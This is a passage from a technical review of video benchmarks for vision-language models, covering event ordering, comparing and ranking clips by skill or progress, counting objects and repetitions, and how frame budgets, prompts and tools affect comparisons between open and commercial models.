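Both tests assume that the model can work out the order from what it receives, which may be false when the frame budget is small. EvOrderBench, by Feng and colleagues, tests whether models can detect when they haven't received enough to determine the order. It consists of 579 event families, each with one recorded episode, one question about which of two actions came first, and four selections of frames. The episodes show people handling objects, and most come from Perception Test, a public collection.

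In one family, somebody opens a notebook and turns on a lamp. The model receives one of four inputs:

- four frames that show the start, the opening of the notebook, the switching on of the lamp, and the end
- four frames from near the start and the end, with nothing in between
- those same start and end frames plus the two that show the actions
- those same start and end frames plus two more from near the start and the end.

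The two inputs that include the actions show that the notebook was opened before the lamp was turned on. The other two show the notebook closed and the lamp off at the start, then the notebook open and the lamp on at the end. A viewer can tell that both actions happened but not which came first, so the right answer is "unclear". Each input that shows the order is paired with one of the same length that doesn't, so a model can't use the number of frames as a clue.

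Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered "notebook" when the input included the actions, but answered "lamp" both times when the input left them out. The thinking version of the model answered correctly for all four inputs.

Feng and colleagues ask about each input twice, swapping the answer letters for the two actions, which gives eight linked queries per family. They tell the model in the prompt that one or both actions may not have happened and that it should answer "unclear" unless the frames establish the order. Claude, an AI model, drafted the questions, frame selections and labels, and at least two people checked each item. In a sample of 128 inputs, two annotators working independently agreed on all the labels for 125.

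The table shows accuracy in percent. The three models at the top are commercial, and the rest are open.

| Model | Frames settle the order | Frames don't settle it | All eight queries right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.7 | 96.9 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 91.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.0 | 96.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, thinking | 95.0 | 83.3 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0 | 69.5 | 33.0 |
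| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | 93.3 | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88.6 | 32.9 | 23.1 |
| MiniCPM-V4.7 | 93.9 | 21.6 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 56.6 | 68.3 | 20.0 |

When the frames determine the order, the best open model is as accurate as the commercial ones. When they don't, it correctly answers "unclear" 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 97 percent for the commercial models. It gets all eight queries right in 67.5 percent of families, while the commercial models do so in 81 to 91 percent. If its errors occurred independently at the same rates, it would have about a 39 percent chance of getting all eight right in a typical family, so its errors cluster in certain families.

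MiniCPM-V4.7 would score higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash on an ordinary ordering test, which uses only answerable questions. But MiniCPM gives an unsupported order for most unanswerable questions. Gemma 4 has the opposite problem and answers "unclear" to 31 percent of answerable questions.

#### What draws an unsupported answer

The unanswerable inputs show neither action, only one action, or both actions but not their order. Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered "unclear" on 74.4 percent of the inputs with neither action, 6.5 percent of those with one, and 24.4 percent of those with both. Feng and colleagues found that every open model was most likely to withhold an answer when the input showed neither action.

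Poor perception can't explain all of this. In separate queries, the researchers asked whether the frames established each action. When Qwen3-VL-32B correctly answered that the frames established only one action, it still put the two in order 98 percent of the time.

Unsupported answers are also right more often than chance. For the models where the researchers could measure this, answers that stayed the same after they swapped the letters matched the true order 58 to 84 percent of the time. Without any images, models were right about half the time. The frames evidently contain hints that make one order more likely without establishing it, such as one object ending up on top of another. A test that forces a choice would reward guesses based on these hints. Such guesses may be good enough for finding a scene in a home video, but not for checking whether a technician followed a safety procedure.

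#### Thinking mode

Qwen3.8-27B and MiMo-VL-7B-RL can run with thinking mode on or off, so comparing the two settings isolates its effect. Thinking raised MiMo's accuracy from 67.3 to 86.6 percent on answerable inputs and from 40.9 to 81.7 percent on unanswerable ones. The share of families it got completely right rose from 10.7 to 51.5 percent. Greater caution alone probably doesn't explain the gain on unanswerable inputs, because it would also have made the model answer "unclear" to more of the answerable questions. That share rose by at most 4 points in all four pairs of models with and without thinking.

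Changing the prompt was less effective. The most explicit prompt raised Gemma 4's score to 94.5 percent on unanswerable inputs but lowered it to 18.8 percent on answerable ones.

Thinking models still make mistakes when the frames start after one of the actions has already happened. In one such case, Qwen3.8-27B reasoned that a green object must have been placed before a red one, because only the green one was there in the first frame. The question covers only what happens during the recorded segment, and the green object may have been there all along, though the inference would be sensible in everyday conversation. On a supplementary set of such inputs, thinking models correctly withheld an answer on 11 to 57 percent and commercial models on 80 to 94 percent. Part of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from how strictly they apply the rule in the question.

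EvOrderBench doesn't show how often such cases arise in practice, because Feng and colleagues deliberately chose frames that leave a gap in the middle, whereas most systems space frames evenly.

### Comparing two clips

The basic step in ranking clips by degree is deciding which of two clips has more of some quality. *Video Action Differencing* (Burgess, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VidDiffBench to test this step. The benchmark has 549 pairs of videos, with both videos in a pair showing the same action, and 4,469 annotated differences. The 18 actions come from fitness, ball sports, diving, music and surgery.

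The researchers listed relevant differences for each action, with help from a personal trainer on the fitness actions and a surgeon on the surgical ones. For a squat, one difference is which person goes deeper. An annotator decided whether each difference applied more to video A, more to video B, or to neither. A second annotator reviewed a quarter of the samples, and the two picked opposite videos in only 2 percent of cases.

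In the simpler version of the test, the model reads a statement such as "the squat is deeper" and picks A or B. This version leaves out differences that annotators considered negligible, nearly half the total. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.8 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 58.3 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.1 | 50.5 | 52.5 |
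| LLaVA-Video | 56.6 | 52.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.0 | 52.6 | 49.6 |

No model did significantly better than chance on the hard actions. All five date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the researchers' error analysis is still useful. They built a system that looks for the frames where a difference should be visible, then has GPT-4o compare them. On the easy actions, it scored 62.7 percent with the frames it picked, 78.6 percent with frames that annotators had marked as correct, and 50.1 percent with random frames. Finding the right moment is therefore a large part of the problem for easy actions. For hard actions, the marked frames raised the score only from 50.0 to 51.0 percent, so GPT-4o couldn't tell the difference even when it had the right frames.

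GPT-4o did well on differences that are visible in most frames, such as which person has the wider stance in a hip rotation (83 percent). It did poorly on the speed of piano scales and on the angle at which a diver enters the water, which can be judged only from exactly the right frame. The piano result may be partly due to the sampling rate. Burgess and colleagues sampled the music videos at two frames per second, and a pianist can play several notes between frames.

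### From pairs to a ranking

To rank n clips, a tester can ask the model to compare all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, then sort the clips by number of wins. Five clips need ten comparisons. If the model is always right, the best clip wins four, the next best wins three, and so on down to zero.

Pairwise answers can also contradict one another. A model might judge that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Each clip then has one win, and no ranking agrees with all three answers. Suppose the true order is ABC and the model gets each pair right with probability p, independently of the others. Contradictory answers arise in two ways. The model can get only the comparison of A and C wrong, with probability p²(1 − p), or get only that comparison right, with probability p(1 − p)². Together, these come to

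p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

| Right on each pair | Right order of three clips | Contradiction | Consistent but wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 21.6% | 24% | 54.4% |
| 75% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 39.1% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 9% | 18.1% |

A model that compares pairs of clips with 60 percent accuracy would put three clips in the right order only about a fifth of the time. Consistent answers are weak evidence that a ranking is right. A model that always prefers the taller athlete would never contradict itself, but it would be ranking athletes by height rather than skill.

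A model can even contradict itself about a single pair, which testers can check by swapping the videos. *MotionHalluc* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with 553 pairs of exercise videos. The researchers show a model two people doing the same exercise and ask whether an instruction, such as "bend your legs more", would make the first person's movement match the second's. Then they swap the videos and ask again. An instruction that was right before the swap is wrong after it, so a model that accepts it both times is probably judging whether it sounds like good advice. The researchers also reconstructed the people's movements in 3D and gave the models measurements such as joint angles. This improved performance by an average of 10.6 percent across all the benchmark's tasks, so at least some of the errors came from misjudging the movement.

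### Skill, speed and progress

Evidence on ranking by degree is more limited than evidence on ordering in time, and it mostly concerns skill. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent results. The researchers asked models which of two people performed better in fitness exercises, gym lifts, figure skating and diving. Judges' scores determined the right answer for skating and diving. Some skating videos showed those scores on a scoreboard, so the researchers masked it. They also gave models a simpler task with still pictures, such as choosing the one in which the hip is lower relative to the knee. Chance is 50 percent on all of these tasks.

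| Model | Still pictures | Fitness | Gym lifts | Skating | Diving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.1 | 51.2 | 52.5 | 58.9 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 69.0 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 56.4 | 60.1 |

Gemini compared positions in still pictures fairly well but was close to chance on fitness and gym videos. The picture task was easier in other ways too, because the researchers removed borderline cases and the question named the body part to look at.

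In skating and diving, models were much more accurate when the judges' scores for the two performances were far apart. An average of 60 percent therefore depends partly on how many pairs were close. A coach could perhaps use such a model to tell a beginner from an expert, but not to choose between two finalists. The study has no human baseline, so it is unclear how well an attentive viewer would do on the close pairs.

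A model can also score each clip separately instead of comparing clips, and sorting by score never produces a contradiction. However, Monte e Freitas and colleagues found that models tend to rate performances too highly and that their scores correlate only weakly with the judges'. Gemini's diving scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.06. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, about 52 percent of pairs are then in the right order, well below the 61.8 percent Gemini achieved by comparing dives directly. Qwen3-VL's correlation of 0.20 on skating corresponds to about 57 percent, nearly the same as its result from direct comparison.

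*WorldReasonBench* (2026) found a similar split when models judged AI-generated videos. The best judge, Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode, agreed with people on 74 percent of direct comparisons, excluding ties. No model agreed with people as often when it scored videos separately. Gemini 3.1 was competitive when scoring videos separately but more than 10 points behind on direct comparisons.

Larger sets of clips don't seem to be easier. In one task in *EgoExoBench* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model sees an expert demonstration and picks the best or worst performance from four options. The 13 models scored between 21 and 30 percent, where chance is 25. People scored 34 percent with one minute per question and 69 percent with three. Removing the expert video changed the scores of three models by less than 2 points, which suggests they made little use of it.

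Part of the answer key for this task also comes from pairwise judgments. If annotators rated A above B and B above C, He and colleagues place A above C without comparing the two directly. This saves work, but it assumes the annotators judged all the pairs by the same standard. One annotator might have rated A above B for speed, and another might have rated B above C for neatness.

Tests of ranking by speed are rarer. *ViSTR-Bench* (2026) includes a task in which a model must identify the faster of two marked vehicles in a driving video. One of its prompts includes an instruction to compare how far each vehicle moves across the frames. A model that measures this distance in the picture could answer wrongly, because a nearby car crosses more of the picture than a distant one at the same speed. A good test of speed would therefore include pairs in which the slower vehicle is closer to the camera.

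Robotics researchers have begun to test whether models can judge progress, which is also a matter of degree. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) shows a model a demonstration of a task and a single view of the task partway through, and asks what percentage is complete. The model should decline to answer if the demonstration doesn't match the view. Other tests ask for estimates at many points in a video and measure how consistently the estimates rise over time, using a metric called value-order correlation.

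*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points out that this measure assumes progress always increases, so it penalises a model for correctly noticing a setback. Suppose a robot's progress rises from 20 percent to 60, falls to 10 when it drops a cup, and then recovers to 50 and finally 100. A model that reports these numbers gets a Spearman correlation of only 0.5 with the order of the frames, while a model that ignores the video and reports 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 gets 1. The benchmark instead compares the estimates with the robot's true progress, which reverses the two scores.

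*HELP* (2026) instead uses value-order correlation only for expert runs, where setbacks should be rare. It also tests whether a model can tell if the robot made progress, stood still or fell back between one annotated frame and the next. A model that always reports steady progress would miss setbacks such as a dropped cup.

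## Counting tests and their results

Models usually get small counts right and large ones wrong. Most video benchmarks contain mainly small counts, so their average scores are a poor measure of how well a model counts in general. Newer tests add larger counts, repeated movements, running totals and long videos. The best models score far below people on every newer test where researchers measured both.

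### The problem of small counts

*CountVideoBench* surveys the true answers in nine video benchmarks with counting questions. In each, the median answer is 5 or lower, and the three most common answers cover 45 to 93 percent of the videos. The most extreme case is VideoCount, a test of counting objects, where the answers range from 1 to 1,203 but have a median of 1, so a model that always answered "1" would get at least half of the questions right.

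Large counts barely affect the average score on a test where most correct answers are small. If nine in ten correct answers are 5 or lower, a model that gets 95 percent of those questions right and all the others wrong scores 85.5 percent, which looks like a good result for counting in general.

To avoid this, the researchers generated 2,600 videos with a program, 100 for each of 26 counts between 5 and 50. The counts are grouped around 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 (18 to 22, for example), so testers can compare a round number with its neighbours. Each five-second video shows cubes or spheres of a single colour, which lie still while the camera turns. In 83 percent of the videos, at least one object leaves the view, so a model may have to combine several frames without counting anything twice. A model that always gives the same answer scores at most 3.8 percent.

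The researchers gave 16 models ten frames from each video. The table shows six of them, with scores in percent.

| Model | Exact match | Within 10 percent | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.6 | 55.3 | 55 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 26.8 | 56.3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 48 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 22.1 | 39.4 | 83 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.7 | 47.7 | 31 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 14.1 | 27.8 | 21 |

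Twenty volunteers looked at the same ten frames for 104 of the videos and gave the exact count 90.8 percent of the time. The best models scored 26.9 percent on those videos. The volunteers' most common answer was right for every video, so the frames contain enough information for an exact count. The volunteers had unlimited time and could step back through the frames, which probably helped. Their accuracy fell gradually, from about 99 percent for the smallest counts to 74 percent for 50 objects.

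#### Preferred numbers

The three leading models have similar exact scores but different patterns of answers. LLaVA-Video-7B used only 16 different numbers, and five of them (10, 12, 20, 30 and 50) made up 80 percent of its answers. It was right for 95 percent of the videos with 20 objects and 94 percent of those with 50, but it never answered "40", so it was wrong for every video with 40 objects.

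Its success at 20 is poor evidence that it can count 20 objects. It answered "20" 716 times, but only 100 videos had 20 objects, so that answer was right about 13 percent of the time. It scored zero on videos with 21 or 22 objects. The model seems to roughly estimate the quantity and then give the nearest number from a short list. InternVL2.5-8B shows a similar pattern. It scored 84 to 91 percent at 10, 20 and 30 objects, and zero at every count in between except 12.

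The choice of counts slightly favours models that prefer round numbers. Multiples of ten make up 5 of the 26 counts in the test, but only 5 of the 46 whole numbers from 5 to 50. Such models would probably score lower if the test included every number in that range.

The wording of the question also affects scores. LLaVA-Video-7B scored between 18.7 and 26.8 percent across three wordings, a much wider range than the gap between the top three models. The researchers didn't repeat this test with the two commercial models, so LLaVA-Video-7B's place beside them may depend on the wording. But LLaVA-Video-7B got every video with 40 objects wrong with all three wordings.

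GPT-5.4's accuracy falls from 95 percent at 5 objects to 7 percent at 20, but most of its wrong answers are close to the correct count. It has by far the highest score with the 10 percent tolerance, so it could be good enough for estimating the size of a crowd but not for checking that a delivery is complete. GPT-5.4 also gives some numbers unusually often, but not round ones. It answered "39" at least 126 more times than any of "37", "38", "40" or "41", and it answered "30" unusually rarely.

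Even in these simple scenes, the score depends partly on something other than counting. GPT-5.4 was right for 34 percent of the videos with cubes and 17 percent of those with spheres, although the numbers and layout of the objects followed the same rules in both sets.

### Counting repetitions

Li and colleagues built PushupBench to test how well models count repeated movements. Its 446 workout clips last 37 seconds on average and cover 375 exercises. Many workout videos have an on-screen counter, which a model could read instead of following the movement, so they edited the counters out. Khoshnoodi and Bargal's RepProbe also tests repetition counting, but mainly to find where errors arise.

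The table shows results for models without extra training on the task, along with a specialist counting network and the strategy of always answering "10".

| Model | Exact match (%) | Mean absolute error | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1 | 2.9 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.8 | 3.6 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.9 | 5.7 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 11.8 | 7.7 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9 | 7.7 | 0.49 |
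| GPT-5 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 0.01 |
| *Always "10"* | 9.9 | 8.5 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8.9 | 8.2 | −0.21 |
| TransRAC (specialist) | 6.7 | 9.1 | −0.18 |

Only the top three models clearly beat a strategy of always answering "10". GPT-5's lead over that strategy is one percentage point (four or five clips), which could easily be luck.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have the same exact match score and almost the same average error, but their R-squared values differ. Gemini's answers account for about half the variation in the true counts, while GPT-5's are hardly better than giving the average every time. Gemini evidently gives higher numbers when there are more repetitions, even though it rarely gets the number exactly right.

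GPT-5 may still have followed the movement but counted in the wrong unit. Li and colleagues plotted predicted against true counts for four other models but not for GPT-5. In one plot, Qwen3-VL-4B in thinking mode answers about 10 regardless of the true count.

The frame rate also has a large effect on accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash got 17.4 percent of the clips right at one frame per second, 36.8 percent at two, 42.1 percent at five and 40.5 percent at ten. The small drop at ten is within the margin of error. A tester who used Gemini's default of one frame per second would have reported less than half the model's best score.

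Li and colleagues report no human score, so it is unclear how many of the errors come from clips that are hard for anyone to count.

### Keeping a running count

*SVCBench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), originally called VCBench, repeats most questions at several points in the video because a final answer doesn't show when a count went wrong. A typical question is how many different chairs have appeared so far. The benchmark has 1,000 questions about 406 videos, and models must answer at 4,576 points in total.

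The object questions cover how many objects are visible now, how much that number has changed, how many different ones have appeared so far, and how many new ones appeared in the last few seconds. The event questions cover brief actions, cuts between scenes, complete activities and repeated cycles. The distinctions matter because, for example, the number of visible chairs rises and falls as the camera moves, but the number of different chairs seen so far can never fall.

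The main score measures how close each answer p is to the true count g:

score = exp(−(p − g)² / (2σ²)), where σ = 0.05 · max(g, 1)

An answer that is off by one scores almost 0 when the true count is 5, 0.14 when it is 10, 0.61 when it is 20 and 0.92 when it is 50. The score therefore works like exact match for small counts but allows small errors for large ones.

Two further scores use the series of answers. One is the share of steps a model completes before its running total first decreases, which should never happen. The other is how often the model changes its answer when the true count has changed. The table shows all three scores from 0 to 100, along with closeness on repeated cycles.

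| | Closeness | No decrease | Updates | Closeness, repeated cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.1 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.0 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 3.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 36.2 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.0 | 84.3 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 71.8 | 59.3 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no video | 18.7 | 95.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo received only the text of the questions, but it got half of Gemini's closeness score and the best "no decrease" score of any model in the table. A high "no decrease" score means little on its own, because a model that always answers "0" never lowers its count either. GPT-4 Turbo also scored higher than GPT-5.4 (50.0 to 35.9) at counting new objects in the last few seconds, probably because the answer is often 1.

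A falling total also means something different for most of these models than for people. People watched each video once and paused to answer. Most models received the video from the beginning at every point and had no access to their earlier answers. If such a model answers "5" and later "3", it has made two separate, inconsistent estimates rather than lost its place in a running count.

#### Repeated cycles

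The scores on repeated cycles are close to zero, but the number of frames the models received explains at least part of this. Liu and colleagues looped short clips into videos of two to three minutes, with an average of 71 cycles. GPT-5.4 received at most 64 frames, fewer than one per cycle. Gemini 3 Flash received one frame per second, or about two per cycle, which is the bare minimum for counting them.

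Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B at frame rates from 0.5 to 4 frames per second, and its score stayed between 0.0 and 0.1. More frames evidently don't help a weak model much. But Gemini 3 Flash improved greatly with more frames on PushupBench, so it might improve on this test too.

LiveStar, an open model that processes frames as they arrive, scored highest on repeated cycles, at 11.1. It changed its answer at only 8.9 percent of the points where the true count had changed, so its score may come from repeating a number that happened to be close rather than from following the cycles.

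In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added the current count to the corner of the picture, and Gemini 3 Flash's score on these videos rose from 3.9 to 81.8. They conclude that the model can maintain a count but fails to see where each cycle ends. The experiment doesn't establish that the model can maintain a count, because it only had to read the latest number. A mark that flashed at the end of each cycle would be a better test, since the model would still have to add up the flashes. The result does show how much an on-screen counter left in by mistake could inflate a score, and why Li and colleagues removed theirs.

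#### Recognising the same object again

Liu and colleagues also filmed a room with one bench while the camera turned on the spot 60 times, and asked how many different benches had appeared. The right answer is always 1, and the scoring formula gives almost no credit for "2", so the score is in effect the share of right answers. People were always right, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from an average of 76.2 percent over the first ten turns to 28.3 percent by the end.

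This test isolates the ability to recognise an object better than counting chairs on a house tour, where a model could also err by missing a chair or mistaking a stool for one. However, it uses only one scene, and most footage doesn't return to the same view 60 times.

### Counting in long videos

In a long video, a model has to find the relevant moments before it can count anything. *AV-Reasoner* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two steps with a benchmark called CG-AV-Counting. It has 1,027 questions about 497 videos, all longer than ten minutes. Nearly 40 percent of the questions require both sound and picture, for example when a sound marks the part of the video where the model has to count something visible.

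Lu and colleagues tested each model on the whole video and again on only the relevant segment. The table shows exact match in percent.

| | Whole video | Relevant segment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Eagle2.5-8B | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4.1, question only | 6.0 | – |

Cutting the video to the right segment added only 6.6 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score and 10.2 to GPT-4.1's. Both models still scored far below people, so most of their errors don't come from searching in the wrong part of the video. The small gain is stronger evidence of this because the shorter segment should also have made it easier to sample the relevant moments closely.

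The test is easier to guess than the score of 6.0 percent without the video suggests. According to the *CountVideoBench* survey, the three most common counts make up 49.6 percent of this benchmark's answers, so always giving the most common one would score at least 16.5 percent. Five of the 12 open models that Lu and colleagues tested scored lower than that with the whole video.

How much sound helps is unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the sound and GPT-4.1 didn't, which may explain part of Gemini's lead. Among open models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts sound, scored 22.3 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which doesn't. VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV also accepts sound but scored only 5.1 percent.

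#### Showing what was counted

A right number doesn't prove that a model counted the right things. Annotators therefore marked 5,845 clues, such as the start and end of each event or a box around each object, and models had to locate them. The score for a question about events or objects is

score = √(overlap × count accuracy)

where overlap measures how well the model's markings match the annotators' (1 is a perfect match), and count accuracy falls from 1 to 0 as the number of markings departs from the true count. People scored 71.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 6.7.

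The human score looks low because the overlap rule is strict. Someone who finds every event but marks times that overlap with the annotators' by half gets √0.5, or 71%. Gemini's score is too low for this to explain. Some of its correct counts may have been guesses, but the task also requires precise times and coordinates, which a model can fail to write even when it has found the event.

#### Listing before counting

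*Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) uses a list to show what a model counted. Its benchmark, EC-Bench, has 841 counting questions and 858 enumeration questions about 152 videos, each longer than 30 minutes. A counting question might ask how many yellow cards the referee showed in a football match, and an enumeration question might ask for a list of every vehicle in the night scenes of a travel film.

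People scored 83.0 percent on counting. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 23.7 percent, and the best open model, InternVL3.5-38B, scored 15.0 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT models appear, from their percentages, to have answered only about three quarters of the questions, so their scores are only roughly comparable with those of the open models.

On enumeration, people scored 78.6 percent and GPT-5, the best model, scored 30.0 percent. Tsuchiya and colleagues call this score F1, which combines precision (the share of listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the model listed). But they report a precision of 60 percent and a recall of 58 percent for GPT-5, which would normally give an F1 of about 59 percent. The 30.0 percent may instead be the share of lists with no errors.

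The models' input again limits what they can achieve. Most models received 128 frames and a transcript. In a video of median length, 47 minutes, the frames are about 22 seconds apart. A piece of evidence typically lasts about 17 seconds, so it has a 77 percent chance of appearing in a frame. If a question depends on four such pieces and their chances are independent, all four appear about 35 percent of the time. The transcript can fill some of the gaps, but people watched the whole video.

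Models did worse on questions with more pieces of evidence. In one example, GPT-4o answered that a video showed AI-generated content 5 times, when the right answer was 26. Questions with more evidence usually have higher counts, so it is unclear whether the difficulty comes from the spread of the evidence or the size of the number.

Asking models to list the items before counting them helped only a little:

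| Model | Direct answer | List first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.5 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| LongVA-7B | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LongLLaVA | 7.4 | 7.9 |

All four models improved when they listed the items, but most of the gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. LongLLaVA's mean absolute error fell from 190 to 52 while its accuracy hardly changed, so listing mainly stopped it from giving absurdly large answers. Listing can keep a model from counting an item twice but doesn't help it count items it never noticed.

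A model's rank in enumeration also doesn't always match its rank in counting. GPT-5 ranked first in enumeration but third in counting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in counting but sixth in enumeration.

### Comparing scores across tests

A four-option test can make the same counting ability look much better than a test that asks for the number itself. *VidNum* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has 1,167 four-option questions about quantities in videos, some of which also require arithmetic or a comparison between two counts. GPT-5.5 scored 59.8 percent, or 46 percent after correction for guessing, and people scored 98.2 percent. Even the corrected score may overstate how often the model would produce the right number itself, because an approximate count is enough to pick the right option if the four numbers are far apart.

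The next table shows the main differences between the tests. All scores are percentages except those for SVCBench, which measure closeness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | What models count | Input | Scoring | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountVideoBench | 5 to 50 still objects | 10 frames | exact | 90.8 | 27.6 |
| PushupBench | exercise repetitions | 5 frames per second, up to 112 | exact | – | 42.1 |
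| SVCBench | objects and events so far | mostly 64 frames or 1 per second | closeness | 96.1 | 37.0 |
| CG-AV-Counting | objects, events and attributes | whole video, some models with sound | exact | 85.0 | 40.8 |
| EC-Bench | objects and events over 30 minutes or more | up to 128 frames and a transcript | exact | 83.0 | 23.7 |
| VidNum | quantities, some with arithmetic | 48 frames | four options | 98.2 | 59.8 |

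Scores for counting repetitions vary too much between benchmarks to conclude from the last column that repetitions are easier to count than still objects. Gemini 3 Flash scored 42.1 percent on repetitions in PushupBench but 3.9 in SVCBench. The scoring rule can't explain the drop, since SVCBench gives partial credit for near misses. The main differences are that PushupBench clips average 17 repetitions, compared with 71 in SVCBench, and that Gemini received more frames per second in PushupBench. Qian (2026), in *Counting Events, Not Seeing Them*, points out that accuracy collapses at higher counts across several recent benchmarks, even when the frames contain the evidence.

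Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on long videos have a similar problem. The model scored 40.8 percent on CG-AV-Counting and 23.7 percent on EC-Bench, both by exact match. EC-Bench has longer videos and provides a transcript instead of the sound, so the difference in scores doesn't show which kind of counting is harder for the model.

The gaps between models and people can't be compared directly across benchmarks either. In SVCBench, CG-AV-Counting and EC-Bench, people watched the video while most models received only a sample of its frames, so the missing frames may explain some of the gap. In CountVideoBench, people and models saw the same ten frames, so its 64-point gap on the shared videos is the clearest evidence that the models themselves count poorly.

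## Comparing open and commercial models

Commercial models have the best scores on most of the tests so far, but open and commercial models often received different frames or, on FineBench, different videos. Under the same protocol, commercial models still lead clearly on counting and ordering. On a broader video test, the lead depends heavily on the frame budget and on which models count as open.

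### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A tester who wants to know how well models use the same evidence has to give them all the same frames. If the goal is to find which model gives the best answers in practice, each should run at its best settings, since being able to take in 512 frames is a real advantage. Both comparisons are fair, but they can have different winners. A table can't be used for either comparison if some models ran at their best settings and others at a default.

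*Recognition-Conditioned Reasoning* (Wang, Han and Tu, 2026) gives an example of how the frame budget can change how models rank. It tested six models on MA-Bench, a benchmark of micro-actions, small movements such as tilting the head or touching an ear. The clips have a median length of 52 frames, or 1.7 seconds. On yes-or-no questions about temporal order, GPT-5.5 trailed with 8 frames per clip but led with a budget of 64, enough for every frame of a typical clip, as its accuracy rose from 58 to 64 percent.

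The evidence for this change is thin because the development set has only 120 questions for eight tasks. Even if all 120 had been about order, a six-point rise would be about seven questions. Wang and colleagues also don't give the other models' scores on this task, so it is unclear whether those models received 64 frames too. If they still received only 8, GPT-5.5 may have led only because it saw more of each clip.

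More frames didn't improve accuracy on every task. With 64 frames instead of 8, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 72 to 62 percent on one task about static details and from 62 to 48 percent on another. No single number of frames suits all tasks, so a tester who uses the same number for a whole benchmark can influence which model scores highest.

Image quality and prompts also affect accuracy. Saving the frames with less compression raised GPT-5.5's accuracy at naming micro-actions from 44 to 48 percent, with the number of frames unchanged. Resolution can have a similar effect, because small details disappear when a model or its service shrinks the frames. Revising the prompts raised accuracy on closed questions from 57 to 61 percent. That gain is twice GPT-5.5's lead over the second-best model, Qwen3.7-plus, so a prompt tuned on one model could create a lead as large as GPT-5.5's.

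Wang and colleagues allowed only 32 tokens for closed questions, which is plenty for an answer letter but leaves little room for written reasoning. Thinking modes are harder to equalise because each maker defines its own levels, which may not represent similar amounts of reasoning. An NVIDIA page, for example, compares Kimi K2.5 in thinking mode with GPT-5.2 at "xhigh", Gemini 3 Pro at a "high" thinking level and Claude 4.5 Opus with "extended thinking". Reporting how many tokens each model wrote would show the difference.

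Access to tools can affect scores even more. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, the model card of a later Kimi model, gives scores on the image test ZeroBench with and without Python. All five models with reported results scored roughly twice as high with Python. If a video test let one model crop and enlarge frames but gave another only the original frames, the difference in their scores would reflect the tools as well as the models.

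Results should also include the exact model version and the test date. Anyone who keeps the parameters of an open model can repeat a test years later, but a maker can change or withdraw a commercial model. New versions also come out quickly. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), so a result from that autumn labelled only "Gemini 4" could refer to either model.

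### Counting and ordering under one protocol

Kwan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Video-MME-Logical*, test counting and ordering with the same kind of footage, sampling rate and scoring rule. A program generated 3,750 test videos for 25 tasks in five groups:

- State tracking has eight tasks, such as following a ball hidden under one of several cups while the cups swap places.
- Counting has five, such as how often a symbol appears or how many different cells of a grid light up.
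- Ordering has four, such as reading letters in the order in which they light up on a keyboard.
- Spatial tasks, of which there are four, cover movement, such as which object is faster.
- Structure also has four tasks, which combine partial views, such as counting objects that a moving shape keeps covering.

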